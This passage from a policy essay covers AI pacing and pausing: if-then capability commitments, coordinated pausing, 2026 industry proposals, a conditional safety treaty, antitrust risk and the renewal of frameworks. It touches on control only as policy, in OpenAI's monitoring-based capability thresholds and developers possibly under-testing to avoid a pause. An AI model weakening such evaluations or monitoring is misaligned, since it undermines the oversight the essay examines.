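An if-then commitment depends on what a model can do. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if necessary. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice and that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

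People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this commitment. Those who think it will arrive soon expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

Nobody can safely run the most direct test, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon. Researchers could instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but most tests are quick checks of knowledge, and Anthropic found such checks inconclusive. Poor prompting can also hide an ability, and memorised answers can make a model look more capable than it is. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards apply once tests suggest that a model is close to having the capability.

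If only one company has such a commitment, it is still at a competitive disadvantage, because rivals can build an equally capable model without the safeguards. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly for this reason.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes linking the companies' commitments. As Felstead describes the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

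Agreeing with this in a survey is much easier than pausing because of a rival's test result. A company might also test less thoroughly if a failure would stop its work. But it has less reason to hide a failure than if it had to pause alone, since reporting the failure would not make it fall behind.

### From an open letter to competing proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

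The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a pause. It also doesn't commit any company to anything, which may explain its broad support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

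In September, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

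Nine days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that each company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the limits could cover computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on capability checkpoints, which would turn their separate if-then commitments into a common rule.

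Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day, but they did not agree to the same thing. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. That incentive protects buyers but not bystanders whom an AI system might harm.

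Others doubted the motives behind the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown can preserve the leader's advantage even if everyone accepts the same rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China's state-run *China Daily* called the plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

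Amodei and OpenAI both published more specific proposals on 30 November. Amodei's outline for legislation includes a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This suggests that a leading company can tolerate a short delay, though Anthropic may have wanted the time even without a pledge.

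OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This would make pledges easier to compare if all developers used the same test text, but it would not directly show whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI also said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and used this to argue for common standards.

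The companies had apparently not reached a joint pacing agreement by early December 2026. Verification was also incomplete. Embedded evaluators had not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, thezvi reports. AI legislation had largely stalled in Washington, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

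An international treaty could also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

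Under this treaty, countries would accept a common rule instead of each naming its own pledge, so the competitive penalty would largely cancel out among companies in member countries, though companies elsewhere could still gain ground. The rule would also depend on the chosen threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to build an equally capable model, so the parties would have to keep revising the threshold. Under one proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to do this, while other researchers want a revision every couple of months.

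The authority to pause also raises the question of who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast proposals that require developers to show that a model is safe with one that would look for tests clear enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. Waiting for proof of danger risks acting too late, but requiring proof of safety may demand evidence that nobody can yet provide, since Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

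The treaty remains a researchers' proposal. The United States and China took a much smaller step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement among companies to slow AI development could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

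Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But a court could still object that one company's failed test keeps another's product off the market. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make the pact work better, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

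A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, nevertheless argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe can increase output and competition. Clubic, which reports his view, also describes a European case in which carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology were fined about $1 billion for agreeing not to do more than the law required. A common AI standard could similarly limit how much safety companies provide.

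Subscribers to four AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to KSL's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the executives' public exchange on 12 September was part of an illegal agreement to slow development. They do not object to companies slowing down individually. Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but the prospect of years in court and triple damages could still discourage a company from taking part.

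The companies have had little official guidance. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that in December 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that they had not replaced them by July 2026. It also warns that companies that help set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said the companies could begin without one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. That is probably the safest course legally, but a company that slowed down alone would still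 lose ground to its rivals. Congress could solve the problem by requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because they would then be complying with a law rather than conspiring.

### Completing the procedure

Safety frameworks would be closer to full pledge-and-review if developers renewed them on a common date, perhaps every six months. Outsiders could then compare the new versions side by side, and no company could wait to see how far its rivals had weakened theirs before revising its own. Renewal every six months would have to be a minimum requirement, with companies free to strengthen their frameworks sooner, since six months is a long time in AI. The main danger is that competitors preparing for a common review could collude on weaker promises. Developers could reduce this risk by submitting their frameworks separately to a government office, which would publish them all at once.

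Competitors could also have a right to object. In the example with *k* at 0.5, introducing a vote that produces a weight of 1/2 raises each pledge from zero to 0.25. With *k* at 1, the vote has no effect, so objections alone may not help when competition is fierce. A company could use its objection to delay a rival's product, and a careless company could block everyone else. An independent body could instead hear objections and require a public answer. This would be harder to abuse, but it would weaken the threat that raises pledges in Harstad's game.

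Under a default of no weakening, the old framework would stay in force until an independent reviewer accepted the reasons for changing it. This would make it harder for a company to drop a safeguard just as it became expensive. But it could also lock in bad standards, such as a test that no longer measures anything useful, and make companies more cautious about what they promise. The reviewer should therefore be able to approve a substitute that protects the public at least as well, and to quickly suspend a rule that proves harmful.

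A serious incident at any company could trigger an early review for all of them. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and an early review would turn that advice into a procedure. Companies could then write the lessons into their frameworks while they were unusually willing to put resources into safety. But they might adopt rushed rules, or leave incidents unreported to avoid a review. Embedded evaluators could report incidents independently, and the review should not automatically penalise the company that had the incident.

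Any of these rules could lead some signatories to leave the agreement. In the three-developer example with *k* at 1, each developer gains 1.5 from a modest joint pledge of 1. If one drops out because it objects to stricter rules, the other two can agree on a pledge of only 0.5 and gain 0.125 each. They would do better to accept weaker rules that keep the third developer in, unless a law or some other penalty makes leaving unattractive.
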